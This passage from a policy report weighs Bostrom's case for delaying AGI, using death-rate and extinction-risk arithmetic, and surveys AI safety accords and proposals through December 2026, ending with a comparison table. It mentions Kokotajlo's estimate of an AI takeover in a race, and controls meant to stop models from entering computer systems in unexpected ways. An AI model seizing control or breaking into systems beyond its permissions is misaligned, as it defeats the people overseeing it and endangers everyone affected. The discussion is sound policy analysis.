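Bostrom's own reasoning partly supports this reply. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI if people became confident that, without it, the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. But he doubts that weaker AI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach patients. Those obstacles would also slow cures designed by a superintelligence, at least at first, so the delay would do less harm than his model implies.

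At today's rate, about 620 million people, or 7.5% of everyone alive, would die over ten years. In the worst case for a ten-year delay, superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths and weaker AI would prevent none. The delay would save lives on net among people alive today only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. If weaker AI prevented half the deaths, the reduction would need to exceed only 3.75 points.

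Kokotajlo would expect a far larger reduction, because he puts the chance of an AI takeover in a race at 90%, though a takeover might not kill everyone. The median superforecaster in 2022 put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4%, and someone who agrees can't expect a reduction of even one percentage point. So for people who count only those alive today, the case for delay depends mostly on how dangerous AI is.

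### What governments had done by December 2026

On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu describes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". The one-page accord calls for four layers of checks at each company, including outside reviews and supervision by independent directors, and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

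The accord first got deadlines on December 3. By December 31, each company is supposed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. These controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. But the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

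Other governments have mostly issued declarations and proposals. The Next Web reported in November that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Later that month the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure and independent checks. Al Jazeera reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year.

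| Initiative | Who has joined | Does it bind anyone? | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six American companies | Not legally | No |
| Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies | No, and it has no deadlines | No |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | No, it is a proposal | Not in the aims announced |
| UN appeal | Nobody yet | No, it is an appeal | No |

The accord comes closest to any of the visions' proposals, because outside auditors could become the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants. But each company hires its own auditor, as Enron did, and no auditor can block a model. Aguirre's caps and Plan A's chip inspections would need binding rules and, eventually, China's agreement. Guterres's framework and the Manchester Compact could provide a place to negotiate those rules, but neither has a text to sign yet.
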